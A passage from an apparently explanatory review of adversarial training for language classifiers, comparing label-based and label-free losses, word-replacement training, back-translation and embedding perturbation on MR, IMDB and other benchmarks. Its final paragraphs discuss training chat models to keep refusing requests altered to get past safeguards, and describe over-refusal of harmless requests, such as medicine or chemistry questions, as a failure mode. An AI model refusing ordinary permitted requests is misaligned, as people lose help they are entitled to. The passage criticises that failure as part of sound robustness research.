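The label-based loss did at least as well as the label-free one. The two were almost equal on MR, and on IMDB only the label-based loss beat standard fine-tuning. When Altinisik and colleagues tested the MR models on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, accuracy was 88.16% with the label-based loss, 81.80% with the label-free loss, and 87.06% with standard fine-tuning. The label-free method was also less resistant to attacks, which they attribute to noisy sentiment labels, but Liu and colleagues would predict that such noise has the opposite effect.

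The MR result also helps to explain why VAT failed on Rotten Tomatoes in 2016. A label-free loss raised accuracy on these reviews by 1.2 points when training used no unlabelled texts. The models are very different, but this suggests that the millions of Amazon reviews used in 2016 caused the harm.

### Training for accuracy and training for resistance

In the same table, training on replaced words lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points on MR and by 0.8 to 0.9 on IMDB. The MR models' accuracy fell more on Yelp, by 3.4 to 6.7 points. But the attacks succeeded less often. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that a replaced word sometimes changes the meaning of a review, so its original label no longer fits.

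On IMDB, back-translation hardly changed accuracy and gave the best resistance to word replacement. It rewrites whole sentences without searching for the model's weaknesses, so it probably preserves the meaning more often. Resistance to word replacement therefore need not lower accuracy much when the labels are still correct for the altered texts.

Perturbing embeddings during training made models little or no more resistant to word-replacement attacks, and on IMDB it made those attacks more successful on average. An attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than one on text only if its budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of other words. Zhu and colleagues had argued that it is strictly stronger because it can reach points that no text can. FreeLB did make the model smoother within its own small budget. On RTE, the largest increase in loss that an attack could cause fell from a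 median of 0.00051 to 0.00030.

Adversarial training of chat models also aims at resistance: the model should keep refusing a harmful request after someone has altered it to get past the model's safeguards. Because the correct response to every altered request is a refusal, a model that refused everything would meet this goal perfectly, just as the TRADES network that classified every image as a ship was perfectly stable. Evaluations of such training therefore need to test general ability and count the harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

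One way to limit both problems is to include ordinary prompts in training and penalise the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original model's. Unlike VAT's penalty, this one compares two models at the same input, so it preserves existing behaviour without making the model smoother. SMART's second penalty and robust self-training work in a similar way. The protection depends on which ordinary prompts are included. If they are all everyday questions, the model may still refuse a harmless question about medicines or chemistry because it resembles a harmful one.
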